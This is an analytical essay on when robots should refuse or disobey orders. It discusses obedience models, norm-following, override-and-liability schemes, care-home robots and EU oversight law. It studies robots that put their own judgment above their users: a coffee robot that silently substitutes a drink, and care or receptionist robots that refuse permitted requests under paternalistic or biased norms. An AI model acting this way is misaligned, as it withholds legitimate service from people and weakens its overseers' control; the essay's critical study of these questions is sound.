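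The best reply is that the conclusion follows only if refusals will prevent more harm than they cause, which depends on the robot's error rate and on the job. The first premise also applies to the people who write the rules. Briggs and Scheutz themselves blame "the fallibility of the robots' human creators and masters". A mistake in the car's rules has wider effects than the late driver's mistake on one road one morning, because it affects every car with the same software until someone corrects it.

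The argument is a good one for letting robots refuse some orders, especially those that endanger other people. It doesn't justify giving the manufacturer general discretion over which orders a robot may refuse.

### When a robot should trust its own estimate

The driver on the ice gave an order that doesn't reflect his wish to arrive alive. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a mathematical model to examine when a robot should follow its own estimate of what a person wants instead of the person's latest order.

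In the model, the person knows their own preferences and the robot does not. In each round the person orders an action, and the robot then takes that action or a different one. The person tends to order what is best for them but sometimes gets it wrong:

chance of ordering action a ∝ exp(value of a / β)

If β is close to zero, the person almost always orders the best action. If β is very large, their orders are close to random. One robot always obeys. Another uses all the orders so far to estimate the person's preferences, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, and takes whichever action its estimate ranks highest. The "autonomy advantage", Δ, measures what the person gains from the second robot:

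Δ = average value of what the robot does − average value of what the person ordered

A robot that always obeys can do no better than the person's orders allow, so a robot can only improve on those orders by sometimes disobeying them. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of the orders never does worse on average than an obedient one, and does better unless the person's orders are always perfect.

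An example with invented numbers shows both the gain and the danger. Every afternoon, a woman orders either decaf or regular coffee from her robot. The robot assumes that she has one fixed favourite and that she names it 80% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.72 if the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. It starts with no idea which drink she prefers.

Each decaf order multiplies the odds that decaf, rather than regular, is her favourite by four (0.8 / 0.2 = 4), and each regular order divides them by four. After eight decaf orders and two regular ones, the odds are 4⁶, or 4,096 to 1, in favour of decaf. If she now orders a regular, the odds fall only to 1,024 to 1, so the robot brings decaf.

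Whether that is good service depends on why she sometimes orders regular:

| What is really going on | Right drinks in 10 days: obedient robot | Right drinks in 10 days: robot that infers |
|---|---|---|
| She always wants decaf but misspeaks on two days | 8 | 10 |
| She wants regular on two days, before a night shift | 10 | 8 |

The robot receives the same orders in both cases, but Δ is 0.2 drinks a day in the first and −0.2 in the second. The robot is equally confident each time because it calculated its odds of 1,024 to 1 on the assumption that her taste never changes. No number of further orders in the same proportion would lower its confidence in that assumption.

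Whether the robot should refuse also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If going without caffeine before a night shift is four times as bad as getting an unwanted regular coffee, the robot should refuse only when more than 80% of her orders for regular are slips.

Milli and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with ten possible actions and ten features that mattered to the person. Robots whose models left out some of those features disobeyed more than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. This suggests giving the coffee robot information about the woman's shifts even if nobody is sure that they matter. If they turn out not to matter, the robot will only take longer to learn.

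A wrong value for β, the level of human error the robot assumes, does less damage. The simplest kind of estimate picks the preferences that best fit the orders, and it leads to the same actions whatever the value of β. In the example, a robot that thought the woman was right 60% or 90% of the time would still choose decaf.

Milli and colleagues also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys for a trial period and checks whether its model could explain each order on its own. If it often could not, the robot should keep obeying. The test improved results in their simulations, but it wouldn't help with the coffee, since someone could prefer either drink. A real robot could ask, "Did you mean regular?" The robot in the paper's model can't ask. When it disobeys, it silently does something else, and a woman who drank decaf believing it was regular would have reason to feel deceived.

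They conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to obey, but for now should err on the side of obedience. The model also assumes that the robot and the person want the same thing, so it leaves out bystanders, employers and manufacturers. It can justify disobeying someone for their own sake, as on the icy road, but it does not support a rule that serves the company.

### Whose property, and whose ethics

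The owner's argument against refusal is just as short, and some respondents in the polls on care robots and self-driving cars made it in a sentence:

1. Owners may use their property as they like, within the law and without harming others.
2. A robot is property.
3. A robot that refuses a lawful and harmless order prevents its owner from using it.
4. Therefore, manufacturers should not build robots that refuse such orders.

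Briggs and Scheutz could accept the second premise, since they call robots "sophisticated mechanical tools for which humans must take responsibility". The best reply is that the argument covers few orders. Owning a robot doesn't give anyone the right to make it block an emergency exit or speed on ice towards another car. That leaves orders that put only the owner at risk, such as Emma's request for a drink if the robot is hers, and orders that put only the robot at risk.

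The owner's argument looks strong when a robot refuses a command because it would endanger the robot itself. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws put human orders ahead of a robot's self-protection, whereas the checks that Briggs and Scheutz designed let a robot refuse for its own safety. But an owner who sends a robot into a flooded cellar to rescue family photographs may be willing to lose the robot. A warning would be useful, but after that it is hard to see why the robot's survival should count for more than the photographs.

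Manufacturers can also reply that buyers accept a product's limits when they buy it. That argument works if the buyer knew about the limits, but it is weaker for limits added later by a software update, like the flight restrictions DJI announced after the White House crash.

If a robot's owner should decide what it may refuse, then at work that decision would belong to the employer, who could instruct the robot to ignore the staff. Workers who object to a robot's refusals would therefore be unwise to rely on the argument for owner control.

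Some researchers distrust the expectation that robots should obey because they link it to slavery and forced labour. Hou, Cheon and Jung (2024), in *Power in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that the word "robot" comes from a Czech word for forced labour. In a June 2025 interview for the podcast AI for All Tomorrows, Tom Williams traced the idea further back, to Aristotle's suggestion that automata could replace slaves and to an American story of the 1860s whose mechanical man stood in for Black slave labour. This history may explain why people take offence when a robot disobeys. It doesn't show that owners are wrong to expect obedience, because slavery was a crime against the people enslaved, and nothing suggests that a warehouse robot suffers from taking orders.

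Users who own nothing have a better argument, which is about where the robot's moral standards come from:

1. People at the manufacturer choose the norms, training examples and thresholds behind a robot's moral refusals.
2. Users have no say in those choices and often cannot see them.
3. Nobody should impose moral views on competent adults without a good reason, such as preventing harm to others.
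4. Therefore, the manufacturer needs a good reason for each kind of moral refusal it builds in.

The best reply is that designers also make a moral choice when they build a robot to obey. A robot that gives Sam's paycode to anyone who asks harms Sam, who never agreed to this. Demanding a robot with no built-in values therefore makes no sense, but people can still ask designers to give reasons for the values they choose. Publishing a robot's constitution would at least let people read its rules, although few buyers would finish one that is 300,000 characters long.

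### Seven troubles with following norms

A manufacturer might try to avoid imposing its own views by building robots that follow the norms people already share. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* argues for this approach. Norms tell people what to do, let them predict what others will do, and help them coordinate, so a robot that ignored them would be hard to work with.

Philosophers of technology have raised seven problems in response. They begin by observing that people follow norms largely because others expect them to, which doesn't guarantee that the norms are good. Most of the seven problems can lead to a false refusal.

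One concern is bias towards one group's norms. Suppose an office in western Europe asks its staff which rules a robot receptionist should follow, and they include a rule that visitors uncover their faces on entering. A Muslim woman who wears a face veil arrives and tells the robot to announce her, and it refuses until she removes the veil. The staff who wrote the list did not intend to exclude her, but none of them dresses as she does.

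The second is paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good. A company could build a robot that refuses any command containing a swear word. A user who understands the norm against swearing and harms nobody by breaking it would still have to avoid swearing to get the robot to turn off the lights. A refusal matters more when a medical robot will not serve dessert to a patient who has never agreed to a diet.

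Letting users choose the norms, which seems to solve this problem, creates a third one, the tyranny of the majority. If 51% of the residents in a care home vote that the robot should not deliver alcohol to bedrooms, it will refuse the other 49% as well. The majority may also support a norm only because nobody has questioned it for years, as many white Americans once supported segregation. John Stuart Mill worried about such "dead dogma".

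A vote is also unreliable if people don't say what they think. The fourth trouble, pluralistic ignorance, occurs when most members of a group privately dislike a norm but go along with it because each believes the others support it. In a 1996 study by Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller, many students disliked the heavy drinking they joined in, but each thought their dislike was unusual. Employees who privately dislike working late might likewise all say in a survey that leaving on time lets the team down. A robot that then refused to reschedule a six o'clock meeting would be enforcing a norm that hardly anyone wanted. Its refusal would also make the norm seem popular, and so harder to object to.

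The fifth trouble arises if designers have the robot watch what people do instead of asking them. People also follow norms that they openly reject, because the old habit is easier. At a firm that sincerely supports equality, staff may still question instructions from female managers more than those from men. A robot that learned from them could ask a woman to confirm an order that it would simply obey from a man. This error occurs at the fourth of the five checks, on social role.

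Norms also go out of date. Europeans stopped shaking hands within weeks in 2020, while office dress codes relaxed over about 20 years. A robot at a company entrance that still enforced the old dress code might refuse to admit an engineer in jeans. Updating the robot's norms from what it observes is difficult because the first people to abandon a norm look like people breaking it. A robot that adapts slowly holds back a change that people want, but one that adapts quickly can learn from a few rude employees that rudeness is normal.

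The seventh problem is that robots themselves change norms. Users of voice assistants learn to give blunt commands, and in a 2019 YouGov survey more than half of users said they were rude to the devices. Such changes could make false refusals harder to notice, though they don't directly cause them. Patients who live with a nurse-like robot have to learn which requests it cannot handle. After a few years they might stop making some reasonable requests, and nobody would count these unmade requests as refusals.

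The critics suggest partial remedies, such as including marginalised people in the design and asking participants whether they endorse a norm or only follow it. These would help the woman at reception more than the 49% in the care home, because the robot there correctly follows the majority's decision.

Human receptionists and nurses also enforce bad norms, so the seven troubles do not show that robots are worse than people. Robots and people differ in that one list of norms can govern thousands of robots, and a visitor can usually change a human receptionist's mind.

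### Whether to build moral machines at all

If norms are this unreliable, designers might do better to leave morality out. Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins challenged the whole project in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (2019). An artificial moral agent, in this debate, is a machine with some ability to reason about right and wrong. Their case has this form:

1. Moral machines would make demands on society, for instance to work out whether anyone or anything is responsible for what they do.
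2. People who want to build them therefore owe everyone else good reasons.
3. The reasons offered so far are inadequate.
4. Therefore, companies should not develop such machines for sale until someone gives better ones.

They examined the arguments that moral machines would prevent harm, earn public trust, stop people from using robots immorally, reason better than humans do, and improve our understanding of human morality. They object that preventing harm is a matter of safety, which does not require a machine to be a moral agent.

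This objection is often right about refusal. A company can keep a warehouse robot from blocking an emergency exit by marking the spot as a no-parking zone on the robot's map. The robot at Tufts had one principle, against acts that might harm someone, which could be called a safety feature with very little loss of meaning.

In their reply, *Making Moral Machines* (2021), Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan expect robots to need moral skills as they enter richer social settings, and see strong reasons to keep developing such robots responsibly. They would also replace the general question of whether to build moral machines with narrower ones about which kind suits each setting and purpose.

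DJI's no-fly zones give some support to Formosa and Ryan, since a pure safety feature stopped firefighters along with everyone else. A fixed limit works well when the hazard is the same every time, as with an exit. But a decision about Emma's drink has to weigh her health against her freedom. Reasonable people disagree about that decision, so a robot that could make it would also give its designers more say over her life. A robot's makers often have the weakest claim to supply moral reasoning in the cases that most need it.

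Other philosophers agree that robots need an ethics but think it should not simply copy human morality, since a robot's role and abilities differ from a person's. For example, people might accept a colleague keeping quiet about a prank out of friendship but not want a robot to make exceptions for its friends.

### The power of the people who build robots

In the argument about makers' ethics, "the manufacturer" is a single decision-maker with one kind of influence. Williams's *Matrix-Guided Technology Power Analysis* describes this influence in more detail by applying Patricia Hill Collins's four domains of power to the choices technologists make. He also asks which social and historical forces push a technology in its default direction, and what alternatives there are.

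In the 2025 interview he connected each domain to decisions by roboticists:

- Interpersonal: whether a robot can persuade people, which is the part that researchers have studied most, including those in his own laboratory.
- Cultural: which stereotypes a robot's appearance and behaviour reinforce.
- Disciplinary: how a robot perceives people and how it reasons morally, both of which can build in ideas about race and surveillance.
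- Structural: which institutions roboticists work with, such as the police.

Williams thus places a robot's moral reasoning, including its grounds for refusal, in the same domain as surveillance. This makes sense for Sam and Riley's robot, which can refuse to take five minutes off their time only if it has been timing them.

His example of a South Korean classroom robot shows how a design can conceal the people behind it. Workers in the Philippines, mostly women, controlled the robot remotely, and the system transferred their expressions to the white woman's face it displayed. The children thought the robot was autonomous. Saying "the robot refused" can similarly hide whoever wrote the rule or labelled the training examples.

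The other example is a German space exploration robot with a woman's figure. A technician told Williams that the chest made room for more computer chips. As Williams recalls it, one of the lead designers later admitted by email that the feminine form was an easy way to attract attention. Users who are told that a robot refuses something "for safety" may likewise have reason to ask whether safety is the real motive, because a company could present a limit that protects its sales as one that protects its customers.

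His analysis is more useful for identifying power than for judging how it is used. A designer who makes a robot object to a sexist joke exercises cultural power, and so does one who gives a robot a sexist body. Preferring the first requires a view about sexism, which the four domains alone do not supply.

The focus on roboticists can also leave out their customers and bosses. Lee (2025), in *Workplace Automation & Labor*, describes the factory as a set of relations among headquarters, engineers, local leadership, managers, workers and the robot. An engineer may write the rule that a robot follows on orders from headquarters. Zhu, Kerr and colleagues want robotics courses to use Williams's analysis to train engineers who care about justice. Such engineers might notice more problems, but they would still take orders from employers.

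Hou and colleagues study power between a robot and its user. Under one definition they discuss, having power over people means controlling outcomes they care about, so Emma's robot has power over her because it can withhold the drink. They also observe that a person who dictates everything a robot does has the most complete form of power, which people seldom have over one another. The user loses that total control if the robot can refuse, but since the robot has no desires of its own, the lost control passes to whoever set the rule.

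The experiments they review suggest that people notice such shifts. People generally prefer to control a robot, although some willingly give up control if the robot is very good at the job. They trust dominant robots less, and when a robotic drawer acted too much on its own initiative, people felt they had lost status.

A manufacturer that wanted its robots to influence people might have more success making them charming than having them give commands. Hou and colleagues note that robots can gain influence by seeming vulnerable, and they cite a warning that very cute robots could manipulate people. In the tower experiment by Briggs and Scheutz, a robot told to knock down its tower protested, and eventually knelt, made a sobbing noise and begged. Of the 23 people who faced these protests, 12 left the tower standing, while everyone whose robot did not protest had it knock the tower down. The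 protesting robot would have obeyed the fourth command, so those 12 people could have had the tower knocked down but chose not to.

People rate a robot more highly if they assembled it themselves, and letting them take part in building an AI system can make its rules seem more legitimate. If a workplace invited staff to help write a robot's norms, the norms might improve, but staff might also complain less about norms that management had already chosen.

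### When refusal protects the weaker party

Hou and colleagues describe a case, from research by Taylor and colleagues, in which a robot clearly helped people with less power. The robot mediated communication in medical teams, which made it easier for nurses to challenge physicians. A nurse who doubts a senior doctor's order may hesitate to say so for fear of harming their career, but a robot can raise the doubt without that risk. The robot did not refuse anything, but one that did could help in a similar way by declining an order that a junior colleague was afraid to question.

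Bystanders may have the strongest claim to protection, because they give no orders, sign no contract and often don't know that the robot is there. The people in the oncoming car could not have negotiated with the late driver, and only a refusal by the driver's own car would have protected them. A colleague who is asleep or absent is in much the same position.

Babel, Hock and colleagues (2024), in *The Human Behind the Robot*, argue that giving a robot low priority can also give low priority to the human it represents. Suppose a robot is delivering medicine to someone who cannot leave home, and a passer-by who wants the lift orders it to wait outside. Obeying would make the patient, who is the weaker party here, wait longer for the medicine, even if it made the robot look modest.

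The same rule can work in either direction, depending on whom it binds. These examples are invented, apart from the first three in the middle column, which come from the story of Sam and Riley or resemble it closely:

| Rule | It protects a weaker party when | It strengthens a stronger party when |
|---|---|---|
| Do not falsify time records | Riley wants five minutes removed from the team's time | The robot refuses workers' corrections but lets a manager cut their hours |
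| Do not disclose personal data | Riley asks for Sam's paycode | The robot refuses to show workers what it has recorded about them, but shows their manager |
| Do not join in insults | Riley wants the robot to call Sam unqualified | The robot treats complaints about a supervisor as insults |
| Do not do anything unsafe | A manager orders a pallet placed in front of an emergency exit | The manufacturer classes a rival's cheaper spare part as unsafe |

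This suggests testing a robot by keeping the act the same and changing who orders it. If the robot refuses to falsify time records for both Riley and the manager, it is enforcing a norm of honesty, but if it refuses only Riley, it is protecting the manager's authority. The Tufts program could produce either result. It applied its danger check to everyone but reserved certain goals for administrators, and in a workplace the employer would presumably decide who is an administrator.

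The test misses some problems. A rule against discussing pay could apply equally to managers and workers and still help the employer, who already knows what everyone earns. One has to ask who benefits if everybody follows a rule like that.

Researchers have done little to find out how often each outcome occurs. Lee presents an analysis in which 59% of human-robot interaction studies treated participants as interchangeable humans, 36% as users in a particular setting, and only 5% as social actors. A study of the first kind can measure whether people like a robot that refuses to hand over a paycode, but not whether the robot would also refuse the manager, because the study doesn't include one.

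## Who may overrule a refusal and who is then liable

A robot that refuses to falsify time records for either Riley or the manager still favours the manager if only the manager can overrule it. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, a short position paper for a conference on autonomous agents, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose rules for when a user may overrule a robot and what the user must accept in return. They have not yet built the system. They argue that a robot must give reasons when it refuses, that people must make the final decision in at least some cases, and that a robot should not stop to examine every order.

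### Four checks and two channels

The robot asks four questions about an order:

1. Feasibility: can it be done?
2. Safety: would it endanger the user, the surroundings (including other people) or the robot?
3. Norms: is it unethical, antisocial or illegal?
4. Efficiency: does the robot have something more important to do, or is another robot due to do this job?

This mostly regroups the five checks of Briggs and Scheutz. Slavkovik and colleagues write that the older scheme overlooks a robot's own schedule, but its third check covers goal priority and timing. Their main addition is a table of the refusals that a user may overrule. The examples below come from the paper, although it does not assign them all to rows:

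| Reason for refusing | May the user overrule it? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not feasible | No | There is no food in the house for a sandwich |
| Unsafe for the user | Yes | A man with alcoholism asks for a beer |
| Unsafe for the surroundings | No | An industrial robot would endanger nearby workers |
| Unsafe for the robot | In an emergency | A passenger tells a taxi to drive off-road, which would damage it |
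| Unethical | Yes | A user wants phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money |
| Antisocial | Yes | None given |
| Illegal | Yes | A passenger orders a forbidden U-turn |
| Inefficient | In an emergency | A user wants a spill cleaned that another robot will clean later |

The robot and the user then communicate through two channels. The robot uses the first to justify its refusal. If the task is impossible, it reports what it tried and what happened. If it refuses for safety reasons, it gives a safety analysis, and if it refuses for efficiency reasons, it explains which of its responsibilities come first. If the order violates a norm, it names the norm and explains why the norm exists.

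In the second channel, the user proves that they have authority to overrule the robot and accepts legal liability for any harm. This is enough to overrule refusals based on safety or efficiency. If the refusal is based on norms, the user must also argue the point with the robot, but Slavkovik and colleagues don't say what would settle the argument.

Suppose a passenger who needs to reach a hospital orders a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn. The taxi refuses and explains the traffic rule. The passenger accepts liability, and the taxi turns. In another version there is no emergency, but the passenger points out that the street is empty and has no cameras. The taxi refuses because the turn is still illegal. According to the table, the passenger may overrule the taxi in both versions if the passenger has the authority, which the taxi company would presumably decide.

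Slavkovik and colleagues treat machines as tools that extend a person's will. They argue that people should therefore be able to make a machine break a norm if they understand what they are doing and take responsibility for it.

### The people who have not consented

The table bars a user from overruling a refusal that protects bystanders because nearby workers cannot consent to the danger or call it off. In the phishing example, the assistant refuses to write the emails because doing so would be wrong. The table allows an authorised user to accept liability and have them sent, even though the people who receive them have not consented either.

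Slavkovik and colleagues could reply that when an order fails two checks, the stricter answer should apply. A U-turn into the path of a cyclist is both illegal and dangerous to someone else, so the passenger could not force it. On an empty street the turn would only be illegal. This reply works for the taxi, but it works for phishing only if losing money to fraud counts as a danger to the surroundings, and the paper discusses that category in terms of physical danger. If the category also covered fraud, theft and breaches of privacy, most of the orders that make people want an ethical robot would move into the "no" row.

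The paper's examples do not fit the table well either:

- A robot guide dog refuses to cross on a green light because a driver is running the red. Slavkovik and colleagues say the blind owner should have no choice here, but the table lets users overrule refusals that protect themselves.
- They illustrate danger to the user with a surgeon who considers a risky operation necessary. The surgeon gives the order, but the patient bears the risk.
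- They rank six of the examples by how acceptable it would be to reject the robot's refusal. Read literally, the ranking makes it more acceptable to insist on phishing emails than on a U-turn to reach a hospital.
- The ranking puts the spill last, as the refusal that people may most acceptably reject. The table allows that only in an emergency, so a user could insist on phishing emails on an ordinary afternoon but not on a clean floor.

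A better rule might depend on who would be harmed and whether they have agreed to the risk. The man who wants a beer could overrule the robot because he would bear most of the harm. The guide dog's owner could overrule the dog only after learning about the car, and the phisher could not overrule a refusal at all. The rule would still need a threshold, since almost every car journey puts other people at a small risk. The passenger on the way to hospital might reasonably impose a slight risk on others, but not a serious one.

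### Who assigns the category

The robot's program assigns each refusal to a row, so in practice the manufacturer decides where it belongs. The user cannot overrule a refusal if the program classes the order as dangerous to others, but can overrule it and take on the liability if the program classes the same order as unethical. A manufacturer that wanted its refusals to be final could class orders as dangerous, and one that mainly feared lawsuits could class them as unethical. A refusal classed as "not feasible" would also be final, and the user may have no way to tell whether the order really is infeasible.

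A robot may also refuse by mistake. If it takes a coat on a chair for a person, it might refuse to move heavy furniture, and its owner, who can see that the room is empty, could not make it comply. Slavkovik and colleagues support override partly because machines are sometimes wrong, but the table does not allow it where the robot could be mistaken about bystanders. They do have the robot reconsider when a user challenges its refusal, so the owner could tell it about the coat, but the robot would then have to decide whether to believe the owner.

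The category matters only if the robot examines the order in the first place. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest three ways to decide when it should:

- The designers list certain tasks, settings or people whose orders the robot always refuses.
- The robot runs its checks when something crosses a threshold, such as a low battery or an interruption to a job.
- The robot checks orders at random and learns which tasks, settings and users tend to need checking.

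A robot that learned from random checks might start questioning everyone on the night shift because some of them had given orders it should refuse.

### Whether accepting liability protects a victim

Liability determines who pays after something goes wrong. The prospect of paying may make a careful user reconsider, which gives potential victims some protection. It protects them much less from a fraudster using a stolen account or a user with no money. Payment also can't undo a death or take back a private message.

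In the beer example, accepting liability adds little, because the man who accepts it is also the person most likely to be harmed. The requirement to prove authority matters more, because if a clinic or a relative controls the robot, the man might not get the beer even if he accepts every consequence.

At work, the employer would normally decide who may overrule the robot, so a manager could overrule it to cut Riley's recorded hours, but Riley could not overrule it to add any. The manager could also tell a junior colleague to approve the change, so that the colleague's name is on the record. To protect Riley, the system would have to stop managers from overruling some refusals, or require the agreement of the person whose pay would change.

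### A care-home resident who wants his bag

An earlier design shows how hard it can be to tell whose interests a refusal serves. *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home* (Paster, Rogers and colleagues, 2023) describes Mohammed, a resident with respiratory problems and depression who misses smoking, which the home forbids. He asks a robot to help him relax and to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes, from another room.

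The robot works through five steps:

1. Global objectives: it has lasting aims, here Mohammed's physical and mental health.
2. Local objective: it works out what he wants now, which is to relax.
3. Plan recognition: it works out how he means to do that. It offers him chewing gum that is already in the room, and when he insists on the bag, it concludes that he wants to smoke.
4. Consistency check: it finds that bringing the bag conflicts with his health.
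5. Mediation: it refuses, gives a reason, and suggests meditation, gum or a talk with a nurse.

The third step is weak. Paster and colleagues acknowledge that Mohammed might want his phone from the bag. He would insist on the bag in that case too, so his insistence tells the robot almost nothing. Suppose he usually asks for the bag three times for his phone for every time he asks for cigarettes:

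odds of cigarettes after he insists = (1/3) × (chance he insists if he wants cigarettes / chance he insists if he wants his phone)

If he is equally likely to insist whatever his purpose, the odds stay at 1 to 3. A robot that always refused would be wrong about his purpose three times out of four. The robot could instead ask what he needs from the bag, or offer to bring just the phone.

The design accounts for Mohammed's lungs, his mood and the home's rule against smoking. Paster and colleagues recognise that a refusal could worsen his depression, so the robot would word it more gently for him than for a visitor. But they give no numerical weights for balancing the two harms, and they leave the system's designers to decide when the robot should disobey. They also admit they assume Mohammed shares the goal of protecting his health, when he might prefer to smoke.

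The override table alone would not settle whether Mohammed may overrule the robot, because the answer depends on why it refuses. He may overrule it if its reason is his lungs or the home's rule, but not if its reason is that smoke could harm other residents. Fetching a bag harms nobody by itself, so the answer also depends on how far ahead the robot considers consequences.

*Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) describes a robot whose balance between a resident's wellbeing and autonomy can be adjusted. In its simulated example, a resident confirms a reminder to take medicine, but the robot does not see them take it. The robot can favour wellbeing by reporting this at once to a care worker elsewhere, or choose a response that favours autonomy. An adjustable setting makes this choice easier to see, but someone still has to choose the setting, and a resident, a worried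 daughter and a care home with few staff could all want different ones.

Robot ethics competitions have dealt with this question in different ways. *Roboethics as a Design Challenge* describes the first, held online in 2021, in which entrants programmed a simulated robot to deliver items in a home. The evaluation considered the perspectives of several stakeholders. According to Robohub's *Should a home robot follow what the mom says?* (2021), one team from the University of Toronto made its robot an extension of the mother of the household. This makes it clear who is in charge, but it would be a poor model for a care home, where the residents are adults.

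### Human oversight under the AI Act

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires that people assigned to oversee an AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output if the Act classes the system as high-risk. They must also be able to halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

These powers belong to whoever is responsible for oversight, which may be a supervisor rather than Riley, who gave the order. It is also unclear whether the power to "override" an output includes making a robot act. If a robot refuses to move a pallet, the supervisor could disregard the refusal and move the pallet with a forklift, but a stop button would not help because the robot is already standing still.

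In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and changed how they reach machinery:

| Robot | How the oversight rule applies | Date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk because of its use, such as evaluating workers | Article 14 directly | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk under the rules for medical devices | Article 14 directly | 2 August 2028 |
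| High-risk under the rules for machinery | Matching requirements that the Commission must add to machinery law | By 2 August 2028 |

The first date was originally August 2026, and the other two were originally August 2027. A manufacturer that starts selling a robot model covered by Article 14 before the relevant date can generally keep selling it afterwards without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly.

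Industry and worker-safety advocates disagree about the change for machinery. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a technology trade association statement, welcomes the end of double assessments, which it says could save a typical smaller company up to €600,000 in the first year, but objects that medical devices did not get the same treatment. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* calls the change "so concerning" because AI increasingly performs safety functions that once depended on mechanical guards or human judgement. The Commission must keep the level of protection consistent with the AI Act, so whether the change does more than delay workers' protections will depend on the requirements the Commission writes.

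### Machinery and product liability

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), comes closer than Article 14 to requiring refusals. Manufacturers must design a machine to prevent abnormal use that would create a risk. A robot could meet this requirement by refusing a dangerous order, but a physical guard or an automatic cut-off might also meet it. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to *The EU Omnibus Carve-Out*, an article by the testing company Intertek.

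Where relevant, an autonomous machine must also tell its operators in an understandable way "what it is going to do and why". This requirement covers planned actions, and a regulator might reasonably expect the same explanation when the machine decides not to act.

The Regulation is stricter than the override table about danger to users. Operators may not change a machine's safety rules if the change could create a hazard for themselves or bystanders. Accepting liability would not exempt them, because it only changes who pays. The Regulation does allow some work with a guard removed, for example, but normally only in a special mode that reduces the risk and runs the dangerous parts only while the operator holds a control. The manufacturer may limit such functions to certain categories of operator.

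Many robots fall outside the Machinery Regulation, which excludes most vehicles, machines designed for the military or police, and household appliances covered by other EU rules on electrical and radio equipment. The regulation might therefore not cover a robot that fetches Emma's drink at home, but it would normally cover one that moves pallets.

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive covers compensation for people harmed by defective products. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. Manufacturers cannot use a contract to escape liability to an injured person, so a user's promise to accept liability would not cancel a victim's claim against the manufacturer. The victim would still have to show that the robot was defective. Courts may have to decide whether letting someone overrule a refusal, or wrongly refusing to bring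 medicine, makes a robot defective.

None of these laws appears to contain a general rule on robots that deliberately refuse commands. The Omnibus comes closest, in a passage about AI that generates images. From 2 December 2026, it bans systems that foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless the provider has adequate safeguards. Its introductory text lists "refusal training" as a possible safeguard. A provider could hardly meet this standard by letting users override a refusal if they accept liability. For this kind of harm, EU lawmakers gave more weight to people who had not consented than the override table does.

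### Which remedy answers which concern

The proposals and laws contain parts of four remedies, which answer different concerns:

| Remedy | Concern it mainly answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Technical: what did the robot detect, and why did it refuse? | Whether the rule is fair |
| Override | Technical: what if the robot is wrong? | Who holds the override, and who else might be harmed |
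| Disclosure of recording | Sociotechnical: what does the robot record, and whom does it tell? | Whether the person can prevent the recording |
| Appeal | Power-laden: who chose the rule, and who can change it? | What to do in the meantime |

An explanation would help Mohammed if the robot had wrongly guessed that he wanted cigarettes, because he could correct it. The explanation would help less if the robot had guessed right and he thought the decision was his. An override would get him the bag in either case. But if the care home gave the override only to nurses, he would still have to ask permission for his own property.

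Disclosure matters even when the robot does what the user wants. In the medication example, the robot documents each exchange, and a care worker reviews the records several times a week. A resident who confirms a reminder just so the robot will leave may not know that someone will read the record. Telling the resident would answer the question about reporting, but a resident who depends on the robot may not be free to refuse it.

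An appeal can change the rule for everyone. If a robot receptionist refuses to announce a woman who wears a face veil, a staff member with an override can let her in, but the robot will still refuse the next woman in a veil. A successful appeal would remove the rule. The people who wrote the rule should not decide the appeal, so at work it may have to go to someone outside both the employer and the manufacturer.

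A person who appeals also needs evidence of what the robot did. The Machinery Regulation requires some autonomous machines to keep data on their safety decisions for a year, but only so that the manufacturer can demonstrate compliance when an authority asks. That limit makes it harder for an employer to use the data against workers, but workers also cannot count on the data to challenge a refusal. Fuller records would help them appeal, but would also mean more monitoring of everyone near the robot.
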